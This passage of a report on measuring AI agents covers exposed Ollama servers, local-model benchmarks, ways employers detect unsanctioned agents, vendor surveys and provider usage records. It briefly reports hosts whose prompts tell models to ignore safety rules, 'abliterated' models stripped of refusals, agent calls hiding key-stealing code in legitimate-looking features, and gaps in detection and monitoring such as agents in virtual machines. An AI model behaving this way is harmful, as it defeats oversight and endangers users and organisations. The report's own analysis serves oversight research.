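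Later snapshots are closer to one another. LeakIX found 12,269 servers in February 2026, and Insecure Stack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* gives about 25,000 worldwide. Elzer and colleagues cite nearly 20,000 from Shodan. They also cite another running total, 152,137 servers over 362 days, from a study by Xu and colleagues.

| Period | Source | Count | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Hou and colleagues | 155,423 | Database entries, many on unusual ports |
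| September 2025 | Censys | 21,100, or 10,600 without suspected decoys | Hosts on one day |
| 293 days | SentinelLABS | 175,108 | Every host seen at least once |
| February 2026 | LeakIX | 12,269 | Servers without authentication |
| After March 2026 | Insecure Stack | About 25,000 | Exposed servers, method not stated |
| 362 days | Xu and colleagues, cited by Elzer and colleagues | 152,137 | Every endpoint seen during the period |
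| September 2026 | Elzer and colleagues | Nearly 20,000 | Shodan search |

Most plausibly, between 10,000 and 25,000 Ollama servers are exposed at any one time, and the number changed little between September 2025 and September 2026. Many may not be usable. Censys sent two short questions to its 10,600 hosts, and about 1,500 answered at least one. Hou, Han and colleagues' *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025), an earlier version of the 15-program study, reports a much higher rate, with 220 of 384 sampled Ollama servers (57%) responding to requests to generate text. The two teams may have counted different things as a response, and slow machines may have timed out.

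### From model server to agent

SentinelLABS reports that over 48% of the 175,108 hosts in its data advertised "tool-calling capabilities", which it interprets as a sign of systems connected to outside software. If that were right, about 84,000 of the hosts would be part of something like an agent.

The documentation doesn't support this reading. Ollama's *Tool calling* describes the same arrangement as in OpenClaw, where the model only requests a tool and the software around it runs the tool. Each request includes the list of tools, and Ollama's server runs none of them. HexDocs' *Tool Use (Function Calling)*, the manual for a library that connects other programs to Ollama, also states that the caller's code runs the functions and that the feature is for models trained to use it.

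The tool-calling flag that scanners read describes what a model can do. Zed's *ollama*, a code change that added tool support to the Zed text editor, makes the editor fetch capabilities from Ollama when it lists the available models, to identify which ones can use tools. A host that advertises tool calling therefore has at least one model that can request tool calls, but its owner may only use that model for chat.

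Applied to the 10,600 hosts that Censys thought were real, the 48% would mean that about 5,100 machines had a model suited to driving an agent on a given day. The number that actually drove one could be anywhere from a handful to several thousand. The 48% is not a lower bound on agents, because there may be no agent software connected to any of those hosts. It isn't an upper bound either, because several people can point their agents at one server, and some agent software takes its commands from the model's ordinary text, which works without the flag.

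A server's operator can see much more than a scanner can, because the requests list the tools. Elzer and colleagues' decoys received requests that offered tools for reading and writing files and checking the weather. These came from strangers trying to use someone else's server, so any agents behind them belonged to the senders. Censys could get closer to a count of local agents by comparing its lists of OpenClaw and Ollama addresses. A machine on both lists probably runs an agent with a local model, or at least has everything it needs to do so.

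Even that would miss the ordinary case, in which the agent software and the model are on the same computer and nobody has a reason to open Ollama's port. An exposed server suggests that its owner wanted to reach the model from another machine or made a mistake. Local models are therefore harder to count than OpenClaw, whose owners often want to use the control panel while away from home. There is also no independent figure for Ollama installations in use, so nobody can say what share of them are exposed.

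### What consumer hardware can run

Another way to judge the size of the hidden group is to ask how many people could run a useful agent at home and why they would want to. *Personal AI, On Personal Devices* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models on seven kinds of hardware and compared them with three provider-run models on eight sets of agent tasks, 508 in total, including handling email, customer service, programming puzzles and research reports.

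The table gives approximate retail prices from April 2026 and each model's average score across the eight sets. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Hardware | Price | Model | Tokens written per second | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radeon RX 9070 XT (graphics card only) | $599 | Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 50.5 | 67.4% |
| Mac Mini M4, 24 GB | $999 | Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 9.5 | 67.4% |
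| Arc Pro B70 (graphics card only) | $949 | Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 16.6 | 73.5% |
| Mac Studio M4 Max, 128 GB | $3,499 | Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 45.2 | 80.3% |
| DGX Spark | $4,699 | Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 20.1 | 80.3% |
| RTX 6000 Pro (graphics card only) | $8,900 | Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 386 | 77.1% |
| Provider's servers | Pay per use | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not listed | 83.5% |

The largest model runs quickly on the Mac Studio because it uses only about 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters for each token. In the test, a model running on a $3,499 computer came within 3.2 percentage points of the best provider-run model. That result is hard to reconcile with the view of the engineer quoted earlier, who thought that models on hardware under $5,000 reasoned poorly.

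The cheaper hardware in the table is much less practical for running agents. An agent's requests are long because it rereads its instructions, its memory and the results of earlier steps. Saad-Falcon and colleagues timed requests with 32,000 tokens of input and 4,000 of output. The Mac Mini needs 90 seconds to read such a request and about seven minutes to write the reply. The $599 card takes less than a minute and a half in total, but its buyer also needs a computer to put it in. Software can avoid some of the rereading by storing earlier work, and many steps need much shorter replies. Even so, a long job on a Mac Mini may have to run overnight.

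Most owners of exposed servers don't seem to be running the larger models. Censys found that about 87% of the models running on exposed hosts took up less than 10 gigabytes. SentinelLABS found that models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common size, on 26% of hosts, and that smaller models were nearly as common. It also found that 72% of the model files used 4-bit compression, which saves space but makes models somewhat less accurate. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used more precise versions, so a typical exposed model would probably score lower than the models in the table.

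### The gap on agent tasks

The averages also depend on agent software that Saad-Falcon and colleagues built for local models. When they instead used unmodified OpenClaw and replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score on PinchBench, a set of 23 office tasks designed for OpenClaw, fell from 96.0% to 62.3%. On GAIA, whose questions require web searches and several steps of reasoning, the score fell from 58.0% to 19.2%.

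The OpenJarvis developers attribute much of the drop to OpenClaw's prompts, tool descriptions and settings, which suit the model they were written for. With OpenJarvis, the same small model recovered to 88.4% on the chores and 41.5% on GAIA. The developers have an interest in showing that their software helps, but the drop without it matters more for estimating hidden agents. A standard copy of OpenClaw running on a small local model fails more than a third of simple chores, so many people who try this will probably go back to a provider.

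The cloud models in this test date from spring 2026, and their makers have since released stronger ones. Newer open-weight models have also come out, including the Qwen version advertised by the decoys that Elzer and colleagues ran in the summer. There seems to be no matching comparison for late 2026. Saad-Falcon and colleagues put open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind cloud models on personal assistant tasks. If that still holds, the best local models in December 2026 are about as good as the best cloud models were between December 2025 and June 2026. That would be good enough for a lot of work, but models at this level need the more expensive machines.

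Most people have little financial reason to switch to a local model. Claude Opus 4.6 cost an average of $0.009 per request in the tests, so someone who makes 100 requests a day would pay about $330 a year. At that rate, a $3,499 Mac Studio would take more than ten years to pay for itself, not counting electricity. Heavy users who spend thousands of dollars a year would recover the cost much sooner, and someone who already owns a suitable computer pays almost nothing extra. For everyone else, the main reasons to run an agent locally are privacy, working offline and avoiding a provider's rules.

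Saad-Falcon and colleagues write that systems like OpenClaw send nearly every request to provider-run models. They don't give a count, but the cost and the performance gap also suggest that local agents are probably a small minority of self-hosted agents in 2026. They probably account for an even smaller share of actions because they are slower.

### What downloads show

Download counts might help where scanning falls short, since everyone who runs an open-weight model has to get a copy of it. LeakIX credits Ollama itself with millions of downloads. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, but many of these are modified versions of the same few originals, and the figure doesn't show how many people downloaded any of them.

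Even an exact download count for a single model would be hard to convert into a number of users. As with OpenClaw's software package, automatic downloads inflate the total, while one person can copy a file to 50 machines without downloading it again. Elzer and colleagues' four decoy servers received 3,832 requests to download models from only 45 addresses. More than half of the requests were for model names that looked like tests of whether the server would carry out the request. A real server that carried out the rest would have added hundreds of downloads to the public totals without adding any users.

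Downloads are better evidence of people's ability to run local agents than of actual use. People need a copy of a model to run it locally, and a sudden rise in downloads of a model that is good at using tools would suggest growing interest in local agents. But a download doesn't show whether the person connected the model to agent software, or ran it at all.

### Which agent work can stay local

Agents no longer need a provider for routine work. On customer service tasks for airlines and shops, the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 91.6%, slightly above the best provider-run model in the test. On programming puzzles, a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma scored 99.1%, against 93.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Several local models also completed all 23 office chores under OpenJarvis. An agent on a good home computer could plausibly sort email, manage a calendar, fill in forms and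 write short programs.

Providers' models still do better than local ones at research and technical troubleshooting. On a set of expert-level research reports, the best local model scored 80.5% and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 scored 95.9%. When the agent had to guide a customer through fixing a phone problem, the best local model scored 86.2% and GPT 5.4 scored 100%. The programming puzzles don't show how well a local agent would do on a large software project that takes hours, where each mistake affects later steps. Running hundreds of agents at once would also take far more hardware than the machines in the table, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested with one request at a time.

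Local models are capable enough for some harmful work. Spam, phishing emails and fake social media posts depend more on volume than on difficult reasoning, and a model on a home computer can write them continuously without a provider noticing. SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts whose standard instructions told the model to ignore its safety rules. Elzer and colleagues' decoys received 501 requests to download "abliterated" models, whose makers have altered the parameters so that the model no longer refuses requests. People who expect a provider to cut them off have the strongest reason to accept a slower and weaker model. Local agents may therefore be responsible for a larger share of the harm than of agent actions.

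## Finding unsanctioned agents inside an organisation

An employer can look in places that internet scanners can't reach, because it runs the login system, owns the laptops, pays the bills and can question its staff. Each of these sources turns up different agents. If an employee runs an agent on a personal machine under a personal account, the employer may not find it unless the employee mentions it.

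### Searching the records

The quickest check is the list of outside applications that staff have connected to company systems. When someone adds an AI meeting assistant to a work calendar, a consent screen asks them to click "Allow". The click gives the assistant a token, a limited kind of key, and the company's Google or Microsoft system records which application holds it, who approved it and what it can read. Adebayo (2026), in *Shadow AI is already inside your company*, points out that this screen is sometimes the only step, with no purchase and no security review. ("Shadow AI" is the industry's name for unsanctioned AI.)

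The list also shows a copy of OpenClaw that an employee has connected to the company's Slack, but it omits an agent that works through the employee's browser, because that agent uses the employee's existing login and needs no token. The company's systems record that agent's actions as the employee's own.

The list also doesn't cover automations that staff build inside software the company already uses. In *Shadow AI Agents*, a guide for small businesses, the consultant Bowling (2026) recommends searching for these separately in tools such as Microsoft's Power Automate and noting who owns each one.

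The next check covers keys to paid services and service accounts, which are logins made for software instead of people. It finds agents that run on company servers, such as a script that logs in to the ticket system overnight to answer support tickets. Several agents can share a login, so the check can undercount them. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of 306 security chiefs, 21% said they managed agents' access through shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions. OpenClaw on a laptop usually has no service account because it acts with its user's privileges.

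Network records show which laptops contact model providers. Canale and Soulis describe Microsoft's check, which compares traffic logs with a catalogue of more than 31,000 applications and can't discover anything outside it. The check finds a commercial coding agent on an office laptop but misses an agent using a local model on the same laptop, because that agent sends nothing to a provider. A newer encryption standard also hides the website's name inside the connection. Researchers can still infer a lot from the size and timing of encrypted messages. One system that Canale and Soulis cite identified which agent had produced a stretch of traffic with an F1 score of 0.866 (1 would mean no misses and no false alarms). But it needs a recording point on the network and gives only a probability, without naming the program or the user.

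An inventory of installed software can find what the network check misses, including Ollama and the models it has downloaded. It still doesn't identify home-made agents, because they appear only as Python, the programming language that runs them, as do many harmless scripts. Canale and Soulis wrote a program called Agent Detector to find such agents on Windows laptops. It identifies programs connected to a model, using providers' known addresses and Windows' short-lived record of website lookups, then checks whether those programs also run commands.

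Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on 12 imitation agents and nine harmless workloads, three of which were copies of the agents that contacted an ordinary web service instead of a model. Two simpler detectors, which looked only at whether a connected program ran commands, flagged all three copies and a routine software installation. Agent Detector flagged nothing harmless and caught every agent in most runs. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that these results are flattering, because they had corrected Agent Detector after seeing its earlier mistakes and each scan began seconds after the agent started.

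Timing matters more in real use, where Agent Detector scans once an hour. Canale and Soulis ran it at 40 random moments on an agent that contacted its model every ten seconds, and it detected the agent 15 times. At that rate, eight hourly scans would have about a 2% chance of all missing an agent that works all day. But a script that runs for five seconds once a day would overlap with an hourly scan about once in 720 days. Agent Detector also missed an agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer running within the laptop, and it doesn't cover personal devices.

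An organisation can use spending records to find agents that run entirely in a vendor's cloud and leave nothing on a laptop, provided the company pays for them. Bowling suggests going through three months of bank statements. Free tools, local models and anything on a personal card won't be there. In one of Bowling's examples, a receptionist uses a personal Zapier account to summarise customer reviews and post them to the company's Slack. After the receptionist leaves the job, the automation keeps running until the card on the account expires. Slack's list of connected applications should still show it, so it is worth checking both that list and the spending records.

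### Asking staff

Asking people is the only one of these methods that can reach personal machines, but it depends on their honesty. Bowling advises asking each employee individually which AI tools they used for work in the past 30 days, and not punishing honest answers. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policy and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), an academic study of office workers, cites research in which people's reports of their own AI use were up to 40% lower than their reports of other people's. It attributes the gap to embarrassment, though people may also overestimate what their colleagues do.

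A list experiment estimates how many people have done something sensitive without revealing which ones. One randomly chosen group sees several harmless statements, and another sees the same statements plus a sensitive one. Everybody reports only how many statements are true of them. If the groups average 1.6 and 1.9, about 30% of people have done the sensitive thing.

In July 2026, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues used a version of this method to ask 1,996 people whether they had used AI to help complete paid online studies, and asked another 504 people directly (*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, 2026).

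An employer could do the same with a statement about running an agent on a personal laptop, but would need many staff to respond. If the totals typically vary by about one statement from person to person, an estimate from 500 respondents would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

### What the surveys asked

Few companies publish what their own searches find, so most figures on unsanctioned agents come from surveys of managers. Companies that sell ways to find or control agents paid for nearly all of these surveys. The most widely quoted is *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Token Security, which sells agent discovery, financed it and helped write the questions. Other sponsors published their surveys themselves, Nokod in *The Invisible Enterprise AI Jungle* (2026), Okta in *AI Agents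 at Work 2026* (2026) and WitnessAI in *The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (2026). The Alliance also ran a survey for the security company Zenity, *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026). Claw Times reports that survey's sample and dates.

| Survey | When | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | Discovered previously unknown agents in the past year | 82% yes, 41% more than once |
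| Same survey | January 2026 | The same 418 | Confidence in visibility into agents | 68% high |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | September and November 2025 | 445 IT and security professionals | Number of unsanctioned agents | 54% said 1 to 100 |
| Nokod | Released April 2026 | 200 security chiefs | Share of staff-built apps, agents and automations they can track | 44% |
| Okta | March 2026 | 492 office workers who use AI | Ever used an AI tool for work without explicit approval | 52% yes |
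| Same survey | March 2026 | 292 executives | Confidence in visibility into AI tools | 90% confident |
| Okta | June 2026 | 306 security chiefs | "I know where my agents are" | 47% agreed |
| WitnessAI | May to June 2026 | US executives whose firms use or pilot agents (70% of 300) | All agents formally inventoried and approved by security | 18% |

The 82% is the share of respondents whose organisation found at least one unknown agent, not the share of agents that are unknown. Suppose every organisation has 50 agents, and each agent independently has the same chance, p, of being unknown to IT. The chance that at least one is unknown is 1 − (1 − p)^50, which reaches 82% when p is only 3.4%. With 10 agents per organisation, p would have to be 16%. A respondent would also answer yes if their organisation had 90 unknown agents and had found only one, so the 82% is compatible with almost any hidden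 share.

Okta's French results show the same effect in real data. In March, 31% of French office workers said they had used unapproved AI, and in June, 88% of French security chiefs reported at least some unsanctioned use. Both figures can be true because, if each person has a 31% chance of using unapproved AI, an office of ten has a 98% chance of including at least one user. The French samples are small, with only about 34 security chiefs.

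The Alliance treats the combination of 82% and 68% as evidence of misplaced confidence. The two shares add up to 150%, so at least half of the respondents must have given both answers. But an organisation that discovered an unknown agent may be confident because its search worked, and an organisation that never searched would not have found any. The Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) also words the finding as "at least one AI agent or workflow", which may include automations that wouldn't count as agents in this report.

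For a random sample of 418, the margin of error on 82% would be

1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 418) ≈ 0.037

or about 3.7 percentage points either way. The Alliance collected its responses online and doesn't describe a random sample. People who have just had trouble with an agent may be keener to answer a questionnaire about agents, and a larger sample would not correct that.

Nokod's 44% is the share of staff-built tools that security chiefs say they track. A share of tools could be more useful than a share of organisations, but this one is an average of 200 people's estimates, and each had to guess how many tools they can't see. The figure also covers applications and automations with no AI model directing them.

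Survey results can depend heavily on how a question is worded and who answers it. The same research firm ran both Okta surveys, three months apart. In March, 90% of executives were confident in their visibility into "AI tools", but in June only 47% of security chiefs were confident that they knew where their agents were. In WitnessAI's survey, 68% of top executives had full confidence in their visibility into AI, compared with 46% of vice presidents, who are usually closer to the work. WitnessAI's 18% includes only firms that meet two conditions, so a firm with a complete inventory but an agent still awaiting security approval falls among the other 82%.

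Okta's 52% is the best of these figures on behaviour, because workers reported their own actions. It probably overstates the share among all office workers, because Okta surveyed only people who had used AI at work in the previous three months. It also covers any AI tool, so somebody who once pasted a paragraph into a chatbot counts the same as somebody who runs OpenClaw every day.

A survey by the software company Gravitee comes closest to measuring the share of agents that organisations don't know about. According to Shadow AI Watch, it found that 47% of deployed agents are not actively monitored or secured, and Gravitee estimates that businesses in the US and UK run 3 million agents. This 47% is not the share of unknown agents, because companies may know about agents they don't monitor, and respondents could describe only the agents they knew about.

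Survey sponsors benefit from reporting many hidden agents, while executives benefit from claiming that they know what goes on in their own companies. These biases push in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. The surveys establish that many of the organisations that answered have found an agent they didn't know about, but they don't measure the share of agents that employers miss.

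### What measurements inside companies add

Some security companies publish what their products detect on customers' systems, which avoids relying on people's estimates. Reco's *The State of Agent Security 2026* (2026) reports 414 unsanctioned AI tools per 1,000 employees at small and mid-size firms, or about 21 in a firm of 50 people. Four in five of the AI tools Reco observed had no IT oversight. By contrast, companies had authorised 79% of their ordinary online software, according to SC Media.

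Reco's count of "tools" includes browser extensions and MCP servers, according to SC Media, so it is not a count of agents. An MCP server is an add-on that supplies tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting the two. An agent with ten unsanctioned MCP servers could therefore count as eleven tools, and a browser extension that rewrites emails may never act on its own. Reco's customers also chose to buy a product that finds unapproved AI software, so they may not be typical. The figure of 414 is good evidence that such software is common at those firms, but poor evidence of how many agents they have.

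Netskope filters companies' network traffic, so it can record which AI applications their staff connect to. Lagonsin (2026), in *Netskope says downstream AI data breaches are surging*, reports that between June 2025 and July 2026, 30% of AI users at Netskope's customers used only personal AI applications and another 14% used both personal and company-managed ones. In total, 44% did at least some of their AI work outside company accounts. Most of this is probably chatbot use rather than agent use, and Netskope can see it only on devices whose traffic passes through its service.

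*Beyond Shadow AI*, Netskope's own summary of the same data (Canzanese, 2026), reports that 75% of the company's customer organisations now have users of Claude Code and 58% have users of OpenAI's Codex, up from negligible levels a year earlier. Like the 82%, these figures count any organisation with at least one user and include approved use. Lagonsin also reports that 41% of the organisations use Ollama. A network filter can't detect a local model running, so Netskope presumably picks up Ollama's downloads or its cloud service. The figure shows that programs for running local models are common in companies, but not how often anyone connects an agent to them.

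Measured data also depend on definitions. Netskope found that 59% of its customers' users accessed an AI application each week. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026), which draws on data from the browser-security company LayerX, puts weekly use at about 18%. Akamai counts people who write prompts in a browser, whereas Netskope counts anyone who accesses an AI application. Some of the threefold gap comes from these definitions and some from the companies having different customers. Neither figure is a count of agents, and Akamai's method would miss an agent running in a command-line window.

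Canale and Soulis cite a vendor that examined nearly 10,000 software developers' machines and found at least one MCP server on 50.8% of them. This is closer to a measure of agents, since MCP servers give tools to AI software, though developers adopt such software earlier than most staff. The same vendor reports that its customers' security teams see about a third of their organisation's AI use. Unlike Nokod's 44%, this figure comes from customers who ran a discovery tool, so it is based on an inventory of AI use. The inventory includes only what the tool could find, so the true share may be lower.

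The two-list comparison suggested earlier for internet scans would also work inside a company. Suppose a laptop scan finds 30 agents, employees who are promised they won't be punished report 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The two lists contain 50 different agents, and the estimated total is 30 × 40 ÷ 20 = 60. Employees who hide an agent from the scan are likely to keep quiet about it too, so the true number is probably above 60.

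### Do bans push agents out of sight?

Blocking is the most common response to unsanctioned AI among the security chiefs Okta surveyed. About 35% block access, and 29% bring the tool under company control. Okta advises against relying on blocking, arguing that it drives use further underground. Goyal (2026) makes a similar case in *Cracking down on shadow AI is making your business less secure*. For the same reason, Canale and Soulis designed Agent Detector to show users a notice about company policy and never block anything.

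The mechanism is plausible because an employee who moves an agent from a work laptop to a personal one leaves far fewer traces in the records described above. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, found that some participants whose employers banned AI used it in secret, and three described using it on personal laptops. One participant who sometimes supervises other employees had "turned a blind eye" to secret use. These professionals rely on AI partly to work around inaccessible software, so they have more to lose from a ban than most employees.

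In Okta's survey of office workers, only 6% of those who used unapproved tools said they hadn't known they needed approval, while 80% found it easier to use their own accounts and 57% said approval was too slow or difficult. A stricter rule would not address either complaint. Canale and Soulis also cite a modelling study in which prohibition left about as much risk as the baseline policy, although that result depends on the behaviour the modellers assumed.

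However, interviews with people who kept using AI can't show how many others stopped. For example, if a company banned the unapproved agents that 100 employees ran on work laptops, 60 might stop, 25 might switch to an approved agent and 15 might move to personal machines. The company could no longer see those 15, but 85 fewer employees would be running unsanctioned agents. Okta also sells the access controls it recommends instead of blocking.

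Whether the remaining 15 are more dangerous than before depends on what they can reach. If company systems block logins from personal devices, an agent on a home laptop can work only with what its owner copies onto it. If staff can open their work email from any browser, the agent has nearly the same access as before, and the company sees an ordinary login. A ban without restrictions on personal devices may therefore reduce what the employer can see, with little benefit.

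The available data don't show how many people would stop using AI if their employer banned it. In 2025, nine in ten of Netskope's customers blocked at least one AI application, yet 47% of AI users still used personal accounts, according to BetaNews' *GenAI data policy violations more than doubled in 2025*. But blocking one application is much less than banning AI, and personal use might have been higher without the blocks. Lagonsin reports that unsanctioned use fell as companies introduced approved tools, then stopped falling around March 2026 and has since risen slightly. Approved tools seem to persuade some staff, but not all, to give up unsanctioned ones.

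Netskope could compare customers that began blocking an application with similar customers that didn't. This would still miss use on personal laptops, where blocked use supposedly moves. A list experiment with the same staff before and after a ban would include that use.

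## Reading what model providers' usage records show

An employer has to search login lists, laptops and expense claims to find agents, but a model provider receives a running record of the work done by every agent that uses its models. Anthropic and OpenAI each published studies of these records in 2026. The studies are the best available evidence of what agents do, but much weaker evidence of how many there are.

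### What a provider receives

If a hotel chain builds a booking assistant on a commercial model and a guest asks it to cancel a room, the model's provider can log the instructions, the conversation and the tool call under the hotel chain's account.

The provider can't tell whether the booking system carried out the cancellation unless the software sends back the result in a later request. If a clerk approves cancellations on a separate screen, the provider doesn't see that approval. It also knows nothing about who the guest is beyond what the guest typed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the most detailed study of such records, gives the example of financial trades. Anthropic can see its model Claude order a trade but can't check whether the trade took place.

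Anthropic also cannot reliably group the separate requests from a customer's agent into sessions, so an account that makes 10,000 tool calls a day could be running one agent or a thousand. Anthropic can follow a job from start to finish only in its own products, such as Claude Code.

### Anthropic's sample of tool calls

Anthropic avoided the problem of sessions by counting tool calls instead. It drew a random sample of 998,481 calls from its public API, the interface through which customers' software reaches its models. Privacy constraints prevented its researchers from reading the data, so Claude scored each call's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, using the instructions and conversation around it. Claude also judged whether a human seemed to be involved and whether the action could be undone.

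Nearly 50% of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Because the sample is large, sampling error is small, at less than half a percentage point for each field's share. The larger errors come from what Anthropic counted and what it couldn't see.

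Counting tool calls gives more weight to agents that make many calls per job. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of coding agents that run on GitHub's servers, contains 28.5 million tool calls, an average of 45.6 per session. If coding agents made half of all calls at that rate, and the other half came from agents that made only five calls per job (an invented figure), coding would account for about 10% of jobs. The Decoder's headline *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* therefore goes further than Anthropic's data can support.

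The 73% for human involvement could be too high or too low. When Anthropic checked Claude's judgements by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported a human who wasn't there. This can happen when an agent sorts customers' messages, for instance, because the conversation contains people's words. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as an upper bound. It also acknowledges that people may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of working agents, found that 92.5% mainly serve humans, and some of the teams interviewed had engineers who could override the agent. More than 27% of calls may therefore have had no human steering them at the time, though a human may have checked some of them afterwards.

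The 0.8% depends on what counts as irreversible. The owner of a file can usually undo an edit to it, for example. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked downloads of 177,436 tools for agents and found that tools that modify things, rather than only read them, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over 16 months. Agents can thus make far more changes than Anthropic's figure might suggest, though most may be easy to undo. At a provider that handled 100 million tool calls a day, 0.8% would still be 800,000 irreversible actions.

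Anthropic can't reliably distinguish tests from real actions. The riskiest group of calls in the sample, with an average risk of 6.0 and autonomy of 8.0, involved hiding key-stealing code inside features that looked legitimate. Anthropic believes many of these calls came from security evaluations, but an attacker who described a theft as a test would leave a similar record.

The privacy rules create another gap. Anthropic's system removes any group of similar calls that comes from too few customers, so uses limited to a few customers never appear in the results. This limits what Anthropic can publish from the study more than its ability to act on misuse, because a provider can examine a single account. But the missing uses may be the ones that matter most to a regulator who reads only the published figures.

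Claude Code, where Anthropic can see whole sessions, gives a better picture of supervision. By default, the user must approve every action. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had run 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for newer users. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before falling somewhat. A later Anthropic study of Claude Code covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, so the company can count the users of its own product but not its customers' agents.

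### What OpenAI and OpenRouter have published

OpenAI's comparable study covers Codex, its agent for coding and office work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, report that the number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. They compared three groups of people who use Codex or ChatGPT, all measured over 28 days up to June:

| Group | Share who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
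|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Business accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

Few individuals use Codex, OpenAI's agent, but it already produces a sixth of the text their accounts generate, so a regulator that counted only users would underestimate its use. The number of users also doesn't show how many agents are running, because more than 10% of Codex users run three or more at once at some point each week. The line between agents and chatbots is also unclear. In one week in June, 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one tool, while about 40% of Codex turns used none.

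The tasks agents are used for vary a lot between providers' records. Johnston and colleagues cite a study of a browser agent from the AI search company Perplexity, whose users gave it shopping, travel, career and learning tasks. In Anthropic's sample, nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, so its figures can't represent every provider's usage.

OpenRouter passes requests to many companies' models, so it can compare them. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenRouter's records of about two quadrillion tokens, which it estimates to be 2% of global use. OpenRouter records whether each response ends in a tool call. Responses that did accounted for 8.5% of tokens in September 2025 and 76.8% in September 2026. Total traffic also grew, so the tokens in these responses increased about 200-fold, from 1.82 trillion a month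 to 371 trillion. Anthropic's February study came before most of that growth.

Tokens exaggerate how many requests come from agents, however. In a small sample of requests from June to October 2026, OpenRouter classified 33.3% of tokens as agent tasks and 33.2% as coding. An agent request used 48,282 tokens on average and a coding request 61,007, compared with 9,477 for the rest. Dividing each share by its average size gives the relative number of requests:

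33.3 ÷ 48,282 : 33.2 ÷ 61,007 : 33.5 ÷ 9,477 ≈ 14 : 11 : 74

Agent and coding tasks thus made up two thirds of the tokens but only about a quarter of the requests. Neither figure is a share of agents, because one agent may send thousands of requests.

It is doubtful that OpenRouter's traffic is representative of how people use language models, although *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, calls it a representative cross-section. The traffic leaves out direct purchases and local models, and OpenRouter's customers use open-weight models heavily. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, a market-research note, reports that Chinese open models went from a small fraction of OpenRouter's usage in March 2026 to more than half. Multiplying OpenRouter's figures by 50 to get a world total would carry over both the omissions and the heavy use of open-weight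 models.

The published records can't be added together. Anthropic counts tool calls, OpenAI counts users and output tokens, and OpenRouter counts all the tokens in a request. OpenRouter also sends some of its requests to Anthropic and OpenAI, so the same call can appear in two companies' records.

### When somebody else sells the access

A company can develop a model without running it for every customer. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes a model's developer from its host and from the company that builds an application on it. Its example is Mistral Large, which the French company Mistral developed and Microsoft hosted on its Azure servers. The host processes the requests, so the developer learns only what the host passes on about them.

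| How the deployer reaches the model | Who receives the text of each call | Whose account is on record |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own agent product | The provider | The user's |
| Another company's product built on the model | That company and the provider | That company's |
| A router | The router and whoever runs the model | The user's at the router; perhaps only the router's at the provider |
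| A cloud company that hosts another developer's model | The cloud company | The cloud customer's |
| An open-weight model on rented servers | Whoever rents the servers | None at any provider |

The name of the agent software can also mislead about which provider receives its calls. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) covers ten days of one engineer's use of Claude Code, during which the agent made about 3,000 tool calls. The employer routed the model calls through its own gateway and encouraged staff to use an open-weight DeepSeek model because it was cheaper. About 79% of the calls went to DeepSeek and about 17% to Claude Opus, so Anthropic could have seen at most about a sixth of the calls its own coding agent made. The employer could see all of them, which few of the employers described above could do.

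Providers also sell access without keeping the data, as Chan and colleagues noted. An automatic filter could still check each request as the provider processes it, but there would be no text to search afterwards. If a victim reported the time of an attack a week later, the provider could look up which accounts were active but not what their agents had done. Chocron and colleagues' method of tracing a harmful agent to its account needs a log that the provider wouldn't have kept. Providers don't seem to publish how much of their traffic falls under these terms, which probably appeal most to law firms, hospitals and banks, where agents handle sensitive material.

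### What developers disclose about their agents

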